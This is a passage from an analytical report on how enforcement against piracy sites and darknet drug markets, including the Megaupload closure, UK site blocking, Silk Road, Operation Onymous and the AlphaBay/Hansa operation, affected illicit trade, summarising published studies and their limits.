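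Every site in this market was still centralized. The study counted visits only to streaming sites, so its data cannot be used to distinguish users who went back to peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent from users who quit piracy.

### Megaupload: film revenue rose

The United States government shut down the cyberlocker Megaupload on 19 January 2012 and seized its servers. Megaupload held about 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of data, much of it film. Closing a cyberlocker removes the files, so every link to them stops working.

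Danaher and Smith measured legal sales and rentals instead of piracy, using weekly digital figures from three film studios for 12 countries. Megaupload shut down everywhere at once, so they compared countries by how popular it had been. In December 2011, 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its streaming site Megavideo, compared with less than 2% in the United States. If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen more in Spain than in the United States.

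After Megaupload was shut down, digital film sales rose more in countries where a larger share of internet users had visited the site. For each additional percentage point of users, weekly sales were 2.5–3.3% higher than the country's earlier trend predicted. The lower estimate implies that the shutdown raised sales by about 50% in Spain, where sales had been small, and by about 4.5% in the United States. Danaher and Smith estimate that it raised digital film revenue by 6.5–8.5% across the 12 countries and 18 weeks they studied.

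Christmas complicates the comparison, because countries where Megaupload was popular had smaller holiday peaks in film sales. The result held when the researchers excluded the holiday season, and they found no similar rise in late January of the following year, when there was no shutdown. The total gain is less certain, because much of the estimate assumes that the relationship between Megaupload use and sales also holds in the United States, by far the largest market. That relationship is largely determined by data from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico.

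Few former users became customers. The estimates imply roughly 53,000 to 66,000 extra sales and rentals a week, while Megaupload and Megavideo had about 24 million monthly visitors in these countries. Even if each purchase came from a different person, that would be about one buyer a month for every hundred visitors. The count covers only digital films from three studios, so the actual number of new customers was higher. The study has no data on what the other users did, and most of them may have moved to another piracy site.

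### Britain: blocking one site, then 19, then 53

A court-ordered block leaves a piracy site running but requires internet providers to stop their customers from reaching it. British courts ordered the six largest providers, with 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. Danaher and colleagues studied all three rounds by comparing heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users. They had records of 24,620 individuals for 2014, but only averages for ten groups of users for the earlier rounds.

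Each round cut visits to the blocked sites by roughly 80–95%, but people responded differently to each:

- After the 2012 block, Pirate Bay users went to other torrent sites or got around the block. Their use of paid streaming services showed no lasting increase.
- In 2013, affected users visited paid streaming services 8% more than they otherwise would have. They visited the remaining cyberlockers less, but not the remaining torrent sites.
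- In 2014, their visits to paid services rose by 7–12%, and they also made less use of piracy sites that the courts had not blocked.

The 2013 pattern helps explain why blocking many sites worked. Several of the blocked sites were linking sites, which had helped people find films on cyberlockers. Losing them made cyberlockers harder to use but didn't affect torrent sites. If the blocks had frightened people, visits to torrent sites should have fallen too. Danaher and colleagues conclude that the effort of finding and learning to use another site mattered more than fear of enforcement.

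The gains were modest. A rise of 7–12% meant one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months for each affected person. People without a subscription became 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to take one out. The 2013 estimate is less certain than the 2014 one because it fell just short of the usual standard of significance under a stricter statistical test suited to so few groups. Use of unblocked piracy sites was already falling among the heaviest users before the 2014 blocks, so the researchers make no claim about how much of that decline the blocks caused.

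The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade group, gives money to the university program that supported this research and the Megaupload study. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher said the program guarantees the right to publish results regardless of what the studios think of them.

### Why the results differ

| Action | What users lost | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal use |
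|---|---|---|---|
| kino.to closed, 2011 | One index; the files stayed online | Down 27% among its users | No general rise |
| Megaupload closed, 2012 | A huge store of files | No data | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% |
| UK block, 2012 | Access to one index | Moved to other torrent sites | No lasting rise |
| UK blocks, 2013 | Access to 19 sites | Down on cyberlockers, not on torrent sites | Up 8% |
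| UK blocks, 2014 | Access to 53 more sites | Down, including on unblocked sites | Up 7–12% |

A linking site is easy to replace as long as the files survive, because a successor can link to the same copies. Aguiar and colleagues cite research that found at least 48 alternative links for half of the items listed on a site similar to kino.to. Megaupload stored the files itself, so replacing it meant uploading the films again. Within days, its closure also led two competitors, Filesonic and Fileserve, to stop letting customers download files that other people had uploaded.

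The British results suggest that the number of sites blocked at once also matters. If only one site is blocked, users can switch to others they already know, but blocking dozens forces many of them to search for alternatives. However, legal services were improving at the same time. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, and paid streaming was more popular by late 2013, so some of the difference between the rounds may be due to Netflix.

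German viewers had fewer legal options in 2011. Digital services accounted for less than 4% of the home video market, and Netflix did not arrive until 2014. This could explain why Aguiar and colleagues did not find that kino.to's users started paying, but so could their browser tracking, which could not record purchases made in Apple's iTunes, a separate program. Danaher and Smith could detect such purchases because they had the studios' own sales figures.

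### How much did legal services do?

The cleanest way to test whether a legal service reduces piracy is to see what happens when its catalogue changes but enforcement doesn't. An earlier study by Danaher and others, which Aguiar and colleagues summarize, examined programs withdrawn from iTunes in the United States. Piracy of those programs increased, but their DVD sales did not. Some people evidently pirate when a convenient legal version disappears, even if they could still buy a disc.

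In the Netherlands, the rate of music piracy fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, while video piracy rose from 11% to 18%. The Dutch researchers attributed the difference to consumers viewing the price and availability of licensed music more favorably than those of licensed video. A general change in enforcement would probably have moved both rates in the same direction. But faster internet connections also made video easier to pirate in those years, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of legal services. Another study found that Spotify reduced music piracy.

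Quintais and Poort (2019), in *The Decline of Online Piracy*, argue that markets, not enforcement, drive down copyright infringement. The evidence that markets reduce piracy is stronger than the evidence that enforcement does not. A Swedish law that made it easier to take file sharers to court was followed by a 36% rise in music sales, but the increase disappeared after six months as enforcement slackened. A French law that threatened repeat offenders with penalties raised digital music sales by about 25%. People in both countries could already buy music legally, and legal alternatives were also available when Britain blocked piracy sites. Legal services can reduce piracy without new enforcement, but enforcement can also increase the number of people who use them. None of these studies measures how much each contributed to the long decline in music piracy.

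The existence of a legal version is also not enough. Aguiar and colleagues cite research that concluded film companies would have to release their films online much earlier and charge much less to reduce piracy.

### Takedowns and piracy traffic in 2025 and 2026

Enforcement is now much larger. In September 2025 the Alliance for Creativity and Entertainment (ACE), an industry coalition, announced that it had worked with Egyptian authorities to close Streameast, which it called the largest illegal sports streaming service. The network had more than 80 domains and averaged about 136 million visits a month, according to Fortune's *Authorities raided Streameast's offices and shut down the largest illegal sports streaming* (2025). But it was apparently a copycat. TorrentFreak's *ACE Shuts Down Giant 'Streameast' Piracy Ring, But the Original Survives* reported that the original Streameast was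 still online after American authorities seized several of its domains in 2024, and that it denied any connection to the closed network.

Three international operations followed:

- From September 2025 to April 2026, police in an operation that Bulgaria coordinated with Europol, the EU's police agency, arrested 29 people and removed more than 27,000 streaming addresses, according to Mann (2026), in *Europol claims major anti-piracy success*. Europol said that the groups increasingly spread their services over several countries.
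- Over 30 days around the 2026 World Cup, authorities seized more than 1,000 websites and blocked 1,970 domains, as Mann (2026), in *ACE applauds Operation Offsides success*, reported.
- In November 2026, investigators from 11 countries disrupted 57 illegal services selling television over the internet and traced more than €26 million in related cryptocurrency payments, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol unmasks crypto trail in €26m illegal IPTV crackdown across 11 nations* (2026).

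Arrests and seized domains measure police activity. They do not tell us how many viewers quit.

The broadest traffic figures come from MUSO, a company that tracks piracy sites and sells protection against them. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) puts worldwide visits to piracy sites at 185.6 billion in 2025, down 14.2% from 2024, after falling 5.7% the year before. By these figures, the Streameast network accounted for less than 1% of global visits before it was closed.

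| Type of content | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 83.4 | −13.8% |
| Publishing, mostly manga | 65.8 | −0.9% |
| Film | 16.8 | −30.9% |
| Software | 11.2 | −24.5% |
| Music | 8.4 | −40.3% |

MUSO attributes the decline in music piracy to licensed streaming. It suggests that site blocking helped move Britain from fourth to ninth place among sources of television piracy. Both explanations are plausible, but MUSO tests neither against a comparison group. It also notes that Hollywood's 2023 strikes left fewer big films to pirate. Its totals omit paid illegal television subscriptions, so some of the apparent decline could come from viewers switching to them.

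Europe's figures show a similar trend over the last few years, but not over the longer term. Piracy of television, film and music in the EU fell by 34% in 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*. A later series that also includes publications and software, in *Trends in Digital Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024), shows piracy growing until the end of 2021 and then leveling off at about 10.2 visits per internet user per month. The latest average is 9.2, according to Bornas's *Digital Infringements in the EU* (2026). These figures do not independently confirm MUSO's global decline, because the EU's website figures also come from MUSO.

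Fourteen years after the raid on kino.to, pirated video still depends mainly on central sites. In 2025, streaming accounted for 97.3% of visits to piracy sites for television and 61.6% for film. Visit counts understate BitTorrent use, since a single visit to a torrent site can yield a whole series, but there is no sign in these figures that takedowns drove most viewers back to peer-to-peer networks.

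## Silk Road and Operation Onymous: what replaced the first darknet markets

People who run illegal drug markets risk much longer prison sentences than people who run piracy sites, so they have a stronger reason to decentralize after a crackdown. Police closed Silk Road, the first large darknet market, in October 2013. In November 2014, an international operation called Onymous closed Silk Road's best-known successor and several rivals. Both times, the trade recovered within months on websites that worked much like the closed ones.

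### How Silk Road worked

Silk Road opened in February 2011. It sold nothing itself, but listed other people's goods, mostly drugs, and took a commission on each sale. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, describe such markets as a way for buyers and sellers to manage risk. Silk Road combined four things:

- Users reached the site through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers so that neither the visitor nor the website learns the other's internet address.
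- They paid in Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can hold under a pseudonym and send without a bank.
- The site held each payment in escrow, releasing it to the seller once the buyer confirmed that the goods had arrived. If the two disagreed, the site decided who got the money.
- Buyers reviewed their purchases, so sellers built up reputations that they did not want to lose.

The trade was centralized because one person ran the site that held the listings, reviews and escrowed money, even though Tor and Bitcoin had no single operator whom police could arrest.

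*Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) examined more than 24,400 items on Silk Road over eight months and estimated sales of about $15 million a year. Soska and Christin estimate that by early 2013 the site was selling about $300,000 of goods a day, or more than $100 million a year. It had about 1,400 sellers by the time it closed, and its rivals were much smaller.

### After the first closure

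On 2 October 2013, American authorities shut down Silk Road, arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht, and seized more than $33 million in bitcoins. Many users went to two existing rivals, Black Market Reloaded and Sheep Marketplace. *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) summarizes research that found the number of sellers doubled on Black Market Reloaded and more than quadrupled on Sheep over the next six weeks. Both markets closed within about two months. Sheep's closure was apparently an exit scam, in which a market's operators disappear with the money in escrow.

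Former Silk Road administrators and sellers had meanwhile opened Silk Road 2.0 in early November, unaware that an undercover agent was on their staff. Three other markets, Agora, Evolution and Pandora, started around the same time.

Soska and Christin tracked sales through these events by copying the pages of 35 markets a total of 1,908 times, and analyzed the data from 16 of them. The largest markets required a review for every order, so the researchers counted each review as the sale of one item at its advertised price. This gives a lower bound, since an order might be for several items. They also filtered out false prices. Sellers who ran out of stock often set a price absurdly high, sometimes at millions of dollars, to stop orders without losing the listing's reviews.

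Soska and Christin's estimates agree well with court records. In September 2014 the administrator of Silk Road 2.0 told the undercover agent that the site was selling $6 million to $8 million worth of goods a month, close to what they had calculated from the site's reviews.

By late January 2014, less than four months after Silk Road closed, total sales on darknet markets were far higher than before the closure. They then fell until April because a large theft of bitcoins from Silk Road 2.0 drove away many of its users, though its competitors were unaffected. By autumn, sales had reached a record of up to $650,000 a day.

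The trade clearly recovered after Silk Road closed, but it is uncertain what happened in the first few weeks. Soska and Christin have no sales data for the time of the closure and could not measure Sheep's sales at all. They believe Sheep and Black Market Reloaded together made up for the loss of Silk Road, but they could not test this. The trade had also been growing fast before October 2013, so it might have grown even more without the closure.

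Cannabis also rose from its usual share of about a quarter of sales to as much as half after the Silk Road closure, Operation Onymous and two large scams or thefts. Its share took two to three months to return to normal. Soska and Christin suggest that people who felt at greater risk switched to a drug with lighter penalties. If so, this was benign displacement, a shift from one offense to a less serious one.

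Exit scams probably closed more markets than police did. Of the 35 markets that Soska and Christin followed, 14 ended in known or suspected exit scams, police seized seven, and operators closed six voluntarily. One of the 14, Pandora, also appears in the American government's list of seized sites. Buyers and sellers therefore had to be ready to move even if the police did nothing.

### Operation Onymous

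On 5 November 2014, police arrested Blake Benthall, a 26-year-old in San Francisco, for running Silk Road 2.0. The next day, agencies from the United States and 16 European countries seized that site and many others. Europol's *Global action against dark markets on Tor network* (2014) announced 17 arrests and the removal of more than 410 "hidden services", addresses reachable only through Tor.

The operation closed far fewer than 410 drug markets. The Hacker News' *More than 400 Underground Sites seized by FBI in 'Operation Onymous'* (2014) reported that the authorities had seized 27 different websites. Some of these had nothing to do with drugs, and the US Department of Justice's *More than 400 .Onion Addresses, Including Dozens of 'Dark Market' Sites, Targeted* (2014) lists sellers of guns, fake passports and counterfeit money among them. Ladegaard's *Crime displacement in digital drug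 markets* used an archived directory to count the darknet markets open to customers. The number fell from 19 to 12, then rose to 22 by mid-May 2015 and 25 by March 2016.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied five large markets for 41 weeks up to Operation Onymous and 21 weeks after it. Police closed three of them (Silk Road 2.0, Cloud-Nine and Hydra, which is not the later Russian market of that name), while Agora and Evolution stayed open. Reviews across the five markets fell for nine weeks. Agora and Evolution also had fewer reviews, and fewer new sellers joined them. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni interpret this as diffusion of benefits, meaning that the operation also reduced activity on markets it did not close.

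But sales began to rise again in the first week of 2015 and soon appeared to be twice as high as before the operation.

Christmas may explain part of the fall, since the nine-week slump ended just as the holidays did, and Ladegaard found that sales on Agora dropped over the holidays for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could not adjust for this because their data came from an independent researcher who had copied the markets irregularly and often incompletely. The apparent doubling of sales is only a rough estimate for the same reason. Soska and Christin, who collected their own data, found that sales were back to more than half their earlier level within weeks, but they had too little reliable data from 2015 to follow the rest of the recovery.

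### Why prices did not rise

Economists who study drug enforcement often treat it like a tax. Sellers want compensation for the risk of prison, so a crackdown should raise prices, and higher prices should reduce drug use. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni tested this by comparing each listing's price with its price the week before. They divided the change by the sum of the two prices, so a rise from $100 to $104 counts as about 2%. After Onymous, the average weekly change stayed well below 2%, and if anything, prices fell slightly.

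They suggest that the sellers who stayed may not have felt any more at risk, or may have held prices down to keep their customers. Sellers could also have raised the real price by sending smaller or weaker doses, which would not show up in the listings. The study also tracks only listings that stayed online from one week to the next, so if a cheap seller left and customers had to buy from a more expensive one, it would not capture the higher price they paid.

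### Did the sellers move?

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also looked for individual sellers on Agora and Evolution after the operation, matching them by name. The table shows how many they found.

| Where the seller had been active before | Still selling after 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 80% | 81% |
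| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

Ladegaard found that of 672 sellers active on Silk Road 2.0 in its last weeks, 298 continued to do business on Evolution and 357 on Agora. Some sellers may be in both groups, but even if the groups overlapped completely, at least 53% of the 672 carried on. These results look very different from those in the top row, where the closures seem at first sight to have deterred almost everyone.

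Ladegaard suggests that the two studies disagree because they covered different markets and used data of different quality. They also differed in which sellers they counted, which probably matters at least as much. The 6–8% figure excludes anyone who already had a shop on Agora or Evolution, while Ladegaard included those sellers. Both results make sense if many sellers on Silk Road 2.0 already had a second shop, because they could keep selling there after the police closed the site.

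Soska and Christin's data support this explanation. They found that selling on several markets at once became common only in 2014, after many markets had failed in autumn 2013. Sellers may have learned from the first closure and the scams that followed not to depend on one site, which made the second closure less damaging.

The 6–8% figure is also a minimum. A seller whose only shop was on a seized market had good reason to take a new name, since the police now had its server. Others may have moved to smaller markets or gone back to selling offline.

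Some sellers would have left even without the operation. Soska and Christin found that half of all sellers disappeared within 220 days. At a steady rate, about 23% would be gone after 12 weeks. In the table, 19% of the sellers who had used only the surviving markets were gone after 12 weeks, so there is little sign that the operation drove them away for long.

### Publicity

News reports about a closure tell the public that such markets exist, and may bring in new customers. Ladegaard (2018), in *We know where you are, what you are doing*, compared ten months of daily sales on two markets with news coverage of police work against them. Sales rose after periods of heavier coverage. They also rose after a court convicted Ulbricht in early 2015, and again after it sentenced him to life in prison that May. (President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.)

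Within two weeks of Ulbricht's sentencing, daily sales by Agora's American sellers rose from less than $40,000 to more than $100,000, and sales from other countries rose from $100,000 to $250,000, according to a 2017 article on Boston College's website. The judge had said the sentence should serve as a warning, but users on the markets' forums described Ulbricht as careless and out of his depth, and apparently did not think the same would happen to them.

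Ladegaard acknowledges that the data cannot prove that publicity caused the increase. The prison sentence may have deterred some people, in which case an acquittal would have brought in more. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found no sign that publicity attracted sellers after Onymous, since fewer new ones joined the surviving markets. They could not tell whether the later rise in sales came from publicity or from growth already under way.

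### Arresting sellers instead of closing sites

In May 2014, American police arrested Jeremy Donagal, who made counterfeit Xanax pills and sold them on Silk Road 2.0 as "Xanax King". They then used his account to make controlled deliveries to buyers, which led to nearly 60 more arrests. The news came out in early June, and the market stayed open for another five months, so it was possible to see how other sellers reacted to arrests without a shutdown of the site.

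In *Shedding Light on the Dark*, Chan, He and colleagues compared American sellers on Silk Road 2.0 with non-American sellers on Agora and Evolution, where police had made no arrests. If news of the arrests frightened people, trade on Silk Road 2.0 should have fallen relative to the other two markets, and the researchers estimate that it fell by 76.6%. The number of sellers making sales each week fell by 58.9%, and each remaining seller made fewer sales. Trade by foreign sellers on Silk Road 2.0 fell almost as much, by 69.4%, although American police could not easily reach them. Small sellers and newcomers cut back far more than large and established ones.

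There was no sign that these sellers had moved to other markets. Agora and Evolution did not gain more new sellers than usual, and few of the new sellers' names matched those on Silk Road 2.0. Chan and colleagues conclude that the arrests deterred people. However, they could not check smaller markets, and frightened sellers might well have changed their names.

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. Silk Road 2.0 was still selling at least $200,000 a day in September, three months after the news. If the arrests had cut its sales by 69.4%, it would otherwise have been selling about $650,000 a day, as much as all the markets in Soska and Christin's study combined at their peak. The estimate may be too high because the main analysis gives each type of drug equal weight, so a collapse in a rarely sold drug counts as much as one in cannabis. It may also be too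 high because the comparison markets were growing quickly, so a market that merely failed to keep up with them would appear to shrink.

Ladegaard studied the arrest of the man behind HollandOnline, one of the two leading Dutch sellers of MDMA (ecstasy) on Agora. The account earned about $11,800 a week from MDMA on that market. Dutch police arrested him in December 2014 but did not announce it until March, so the arrest could not have frightened his competitors in the meantime. Weekly sales by 18 established competitors rose by a total of about $7,000, replacing almost 60% of what he had sold. Ladegaard describes the arrest as moderately successful in reducing Dutch MDMA sales, but the estimated effect in the statistical model is a fall of about 2%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

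The two cases suggest that an arrest deters other sellers only if they hear about it. Otherwise, they take over the arrested seller's business. This is hard to reconcile with Ladegaard's finding that news about enforcement increased trade. Perhaps arrests of ordinary sellers frighten other sellers, while news of a market's closure or its founder's trial mainly attracts buyers, but no study has tested this directly.

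In practice, police often do both. The seizure of DarkMarket in 2021 gave investigators evidence that led to 150 arrests, according to the American tax agency, the IRS (2021). Europol's *270 arrested in global dark web crackdown* (2025) attributes the 270 arrests to intelligence from four closed markets. A central site is useful to police partly because it collects information about so many users.

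### Were the successors more distributed?

After Silk Road closed, the darknet trade spread across more markets. Silk Road had nearly a monopoly in early 2013, whereas Ladegaard counted an average of 18 markets open at any one time between February 2014 and June 2018. There were also about 11 "vendor shops", sites that usually belonged to a single seller. Ladegaard calls this growth "decentralization", but in the terms used here it is fragmentation, because each site still had an operator and a server.

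The chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan called Silk Road 2.0 a "nearly identical criminal enterprise" to the original (CoinDesk, 2014). Police stopped it in the same way, by arresting its operator and seizing its server. More than ten years later, markets still had people in charge. The US Department of Justice named and charged the founder and operator of Nemesis, one of the four markets behind the 2025 arrests.

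Operation Onymous reversed some of the fragmentation. Soska and Christin concluded that its main effect was to concentrate trade on Agora and Evolution. By early 2015, Evolution accounted for about 72% of the reviews that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni counted.

The biggest design change was in payment. On Silk Road the operator controlled all the escrowed money, so buyers and sellers lost it when police closed the site. Some later markets offered "multisignature" escrow, in which any two of the buyer, the seller and the market can release a payment. The operator cannot take the money alone, and the buyer and seller can still complete the sale if the market disappears. This removes one central point of failure, but the market still runs the listings and reviews and helps settle disputes.

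Few people used multisignature escrow. Evolution claimed to offer it, but its version did not work properly and most customers relied on ordinary escrow. In March 2015 the operators closed the site and left with the money. Sellers also used encryption more after the closures, and some markets strengthened their login procedures.

Sellers became less dependent on any one site, since those with shops on several markets could survive the loss of one. After Onymous, some users discussed trading through software with no central site, such as OpenBazaar. But when sales recovered in early 2015, the recovery took place on Evolution and Agora, which were both centralized markets.

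## AlphaBay and Hansa: a police operation that used displacement, 2017

After police closed Silk Road and its successors, many sellers moved to another central market. By 2017 this was so predictable that police built an operation around it. Dutch police secretly took control of a market called Hansa in June, and the FBI closed the largest market, AlphaBay, in July. Many AlphaBay users then moved to Hansa, where police could read their orders and messages. Researchers usually call the whole campaign Operation Bayonet, but *Crypto-market enforcement* (Afilipoaie and Shortis, 2018) uses that name only for the AlphaBay half.

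### How the operation worked

The National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre's *Drugs and New Technologies Issue 9, December 2017* (2017) ranks Hansa as the third-largest of the 14 markets that Australian researchers were monitoring in the first half of 2017, behind AlphaBay and Dream Market. The Dutch investigation began with a tip about the location of a server and lasted about a year. German authorities arrested Hansa's two administrators, and Dutch police took over the site on 20 June 2017. The police had obtained the site's source code and used it to turn off the encryption of private messages, which let them read the addresses that buyers sent to sellers. Trade went on as usual, and nobody appears to have noticed the takeover.

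On 5 July, American authorities closed AlphaBay. The FBI estimated that it had 40,000 sellers and more than 200,000 customers, and that over $1 billion had passed through it since 2014. Police in Thailand arrested its administrator, a 25-year-old Canadian named Alexandre Cazes, who died in custody a week later.

The FBI did not announce the closure at first, and many AlphaBay users suspected an exit scam, which is what the FBI wanted them to think. The leader of the Dutch team told Krebs on Security (2017) that the idea was to hit users harder when they "think they're just moving to another market".

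*AlphaBay and Hansa taken down in coordinated operations* (2017) reported that new registrations on Hansa rose eightfold. The police, posing as the administrators, temporarily suspended registration. Afilipoaie and Shortis note that this aroused no suspicion because other markets had done the same when a rival's closure brought a rush of new users. On 18 July Hansa, still under police control, banned the sale of fentanyl, an opioid many times stronger than heroin.

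Police closed Hansa on 20 July and announced both operations. They said they had controlled the site for 27 days, monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. At that rate, roughly 27,000 transactions took place while they ran the market.

### Why it threatened trust as well as supply

In an ordinary takedown, users lose whatever they had in escrow and perhaps a few weeks of trade, and they can limit the loss by moving quickly to another site. Operation Bayonet made moving dangerous too. Anyone who joined a new market after 20 July had to consider that police might be running it, and a market that police ran well would look exactly like a genuine one. The leader of the Dutch team described the aim as "Breaking the trust".

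Even a slight suspicion that the police run a new market could deter a seller. A seller might make $2,000 a month and be willing to give up $200,000 to avoid being identified and sent to prison. For that seller, a 1% chance that the police run the market is an expected loss of $2,000, which cancels the first month's profit.

The threat also extended to markets that police had never targeted. If users abandoned those markets too, the operation would have produced a diffusion of benefits with almost no extra police work.

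Police could impersonate Hansa's administrators because the market was centrally run and everyone's messages passed through its servers. They could not have done this on a market with no operator. The operation therefore gave users another reason to want a decentralized market, besides the risk of closure, whether or not they acted on it.

### The new sellers on Dream Market

Dream Market, which had opened in late 2013, became the largest market after the operation. In *Lost in the Dream*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) studied the 220 sellers who registered there between 1 July and 1 September 2017. They had copied Dream's user forum daily since 2014, which gave them each seller's registration date. They looked up each seller in Grams, a darknet market search engine that linked accounts on different markets if they shared a username or an encryption key. Sellers publish these keys so that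 buyers can message them privately, and the keys also help buyers recognize them.

About 50% of the 220 sellers came from AlphaBay alone, 8% from both markets and 2% from Hansa alone, while 40% had no known past. The paper's text gives the AlphaBay share as 40%, but its chart shows 50%, which fits the paper's count of 131 sellers (60% of the total) previously active on AlphaBay, Hansa or both. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an earlier factsheet by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues on 195 of these sellers, has almost the same breakdown.

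Of the 131 sellers with a known past, 66% kept both their username and their key, 20% changed only the key, 8% changed only the username, and 6% changed both but left other traces. The earlier factsheet put the share who changed neither at 54%. The later version has only 14 more sellers with a known past but about 23 more who changed neither, so the researchers must have reclassified some sellers, and the exact percentages deserve little weight.

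Van Wegberg and Verburgh were most struck by how few sellers came from Hansa, and by the timing of the arrivals. Sellers from AlphaBay arrived in a rush after 5 July and had mostly stopped by the last week of the month. After Hansa closed, the number of arrivals from Hansa stopped growing, while the number with no known past kept rising. The researchers suggest that many of these apparent newcomers were experienced sellers who no longer dared to use their old names. They compare such a seller to a Michelin-starred restaurant that moves to another city and changes its name, so its customers can't find it.

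This would be a real loss to the sellers, but the study cannot show how many of them suffered it. Some of the 89 sellers with no known past were probably beginners. Ladegaard had found that darknet sales rose after heavy news coverage of police work, and Operation Bayonet was also heavily covered. The study does not report what share of Dream's new sellers had no known past in an ordinary month, so it is unclear whether 40% is high.

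Few sellers would have been identifiable as coming from Hansa in any case, because it was much smaller than AlphaBay and some of its sellers also traded on AlphaBay, which puts them in the 8%. Others may have quit. Sellers who already had a shop on Dream did not need to register again, so the study does not include them. When police closed Silk Road 2.0, many of its sellers apparently already had shops on other markets.

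Starting over may also be less damaging than the restaurant comparison implies. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* examined eight markets between 2011 and 2023 and found that feedback scores, including scores brought from other markets, helped explain how long sellers lasted. But the scores were not the main predictor of how much money sellers later made. Sellers who earned money quickly after joining a market typically ended up making the most, and an experienced seller might still earn quickly under a new name.

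### Did buyers become more cautious?

Chua measured loss of trust by comparing the revenue of five-star and four-star sellers, since nervous buyers are more likely to insist on five stars. In Chua's estimates, the takedown of AlphaBay did not reduce trust, but the impersonation of Hansa did. The revenue gap between five-star and four-star sellers grew by 32.5 percentage points. If five-star sellers had been earning 20% more than four-star sellers, they would now be earning 52.5% more. Sales also became concentrated among fewer sellers.

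If Chua is right, sellers who gave up their old names lost their ratings when buyers cared most about them. The result is also evidence against the idea that crackdowns disperse an activity, since the best-reviewed sellers gained at the expense of the rest. But revenue is an indirect measure of trust, and the gap could also have widened because highly rated sellers were better organized and resumed trading sooner.

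In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, Bradley and Stringhini studied what people wrote at the time on two Reddit forums about darknet markets. The forums had been busy since AlphaBay disappeared. In the week when news of police involvement broke, the number of people posting rose again, from about 15,000 to 22,000. Operation Hyperion, the previous autumn, had caused no noticeable increase. Police in several countries had contacted suspected buyers and sellers by letter, by phone or in person, mostly to warn them, and forum users regarded the operation as mild.

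Forum users were mainly upset about lost money before they knew that police had closed AlphaBay. Of 132 comments on whether to go on trading, only two were from people who intended to leave for good and seven from people planning a break. Users recommended Hansa most often as a replacement. They liked its multisignature escrow, which was supposed to protect them from dishonest operators, and only three comments expressed dislike of the site.

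After 13 July, when news of Cazes's arrest and death reached the forums, people worried less about their money and more about what the police knew. Financial losses made up 13% of the consequences people reported, down from over 60%. About 85% of the comments that stated a clear intention came from users who planned to carry on, though often with conditions, such as making only small purchases from sellers they already trusted. The share who planned to stop or pause had perhaps doubled, from 7% to around 15%. About 19% of the comments that gave an opinion on the operation's success described it as successful, and other users often accused the people who wrote them of spreading panic.

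The forums provide the clearest evidence that the deception worked as intended. Once users knew that police had steered them to Hansa, some reasoned that Dream, the obvious next choice, must be a trap as well. Dream also went offline several times that month, but the smaller markets had too few sellers. Bradley and Stringhini found that people struggled to settle on a market to recommend.

Some contributors wanted future markets to be decentralized so that they would be harder to close. But the two alternatives they discussed most, Dream and Traderoute, were both ordinary centralized sites.

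Forum comments show what people said they would do, and some commenters may never have bought anything on a darknet market. People frightened into quitting may also have stopped posting, in which case the 85% is too high.

### How quickly trade recovered

Dream Market's growth is the simplest evidence that users kept trading. Its forum had about 10,000 users at the start of 2017 and almost 20,000 nine months later. New registrations rose from about 20 a day to more than 60 in July, and reached 180 on some days.

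The doubling overstates the operation's effect, because Dream was already growing. At 20 new users a day, it would have gained about 5,500 over the nine months anyway. That leaves at most about 4,500 extra, or about 2% of AlphaBay's 200,000 customers. But most buyers never join a market's forum, so the number who moved was probably much higher.

Sales are a better test. A team at the Oxford Internet Institute happened to start collecting data on darknet markets a few weeks before the closures. *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?* (Dittus, 2017) reports that total trade fell when AlphaBay closed, and that Hansa's sales more than doubled the following week. Total trade returned to its previous level in less than a month.

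This looks like the recovery after earlier takedowns, but the published figures stop at the end of July, less than two weeks after police revealed that they had been running Hansa. The figures are also based on buyers' reviews, which often appear days or weeks after a sale, so some late-July reviews must have been for purchases made before the announcement. The data are therefore good evidence that AlphaBay's closure did not reduce trade for long, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the deception.

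Police gave a more favorable account. Europol's *Crime on the Dark Web* (May 2018) said, without supporting figures, that transactions had fallen and that many sellers who had lost two shops in quick succession were reluctant to open a third.

Both accounts could be true of different periods. Dittus noted in November 2017 that more markets had closed since the summer and that others faced extortion attempts and denial-of-service attacks. The National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre also found that the remaining markets, including Dream, were offline for long periods. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis later estimated that darknet market activity almost doubled during 2018 and exceeded $600 million for the year, according to Bitcoin Magazine. This rise suggests that trade was at a low point when 2018 began, which gives Europol's account some support, but it also means that any decline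 was temporary.

Distrust seems to have lasted longer than the fall in sales. The security company Trend Micro found widespread fear that police were monitoring markets or that administrators would run off with the money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web*. One response was DarkNet Trust, a new site that checked sellers' reputations, so users dealt with their distrust of central markets partly by relying on another central service.

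### What later closures did

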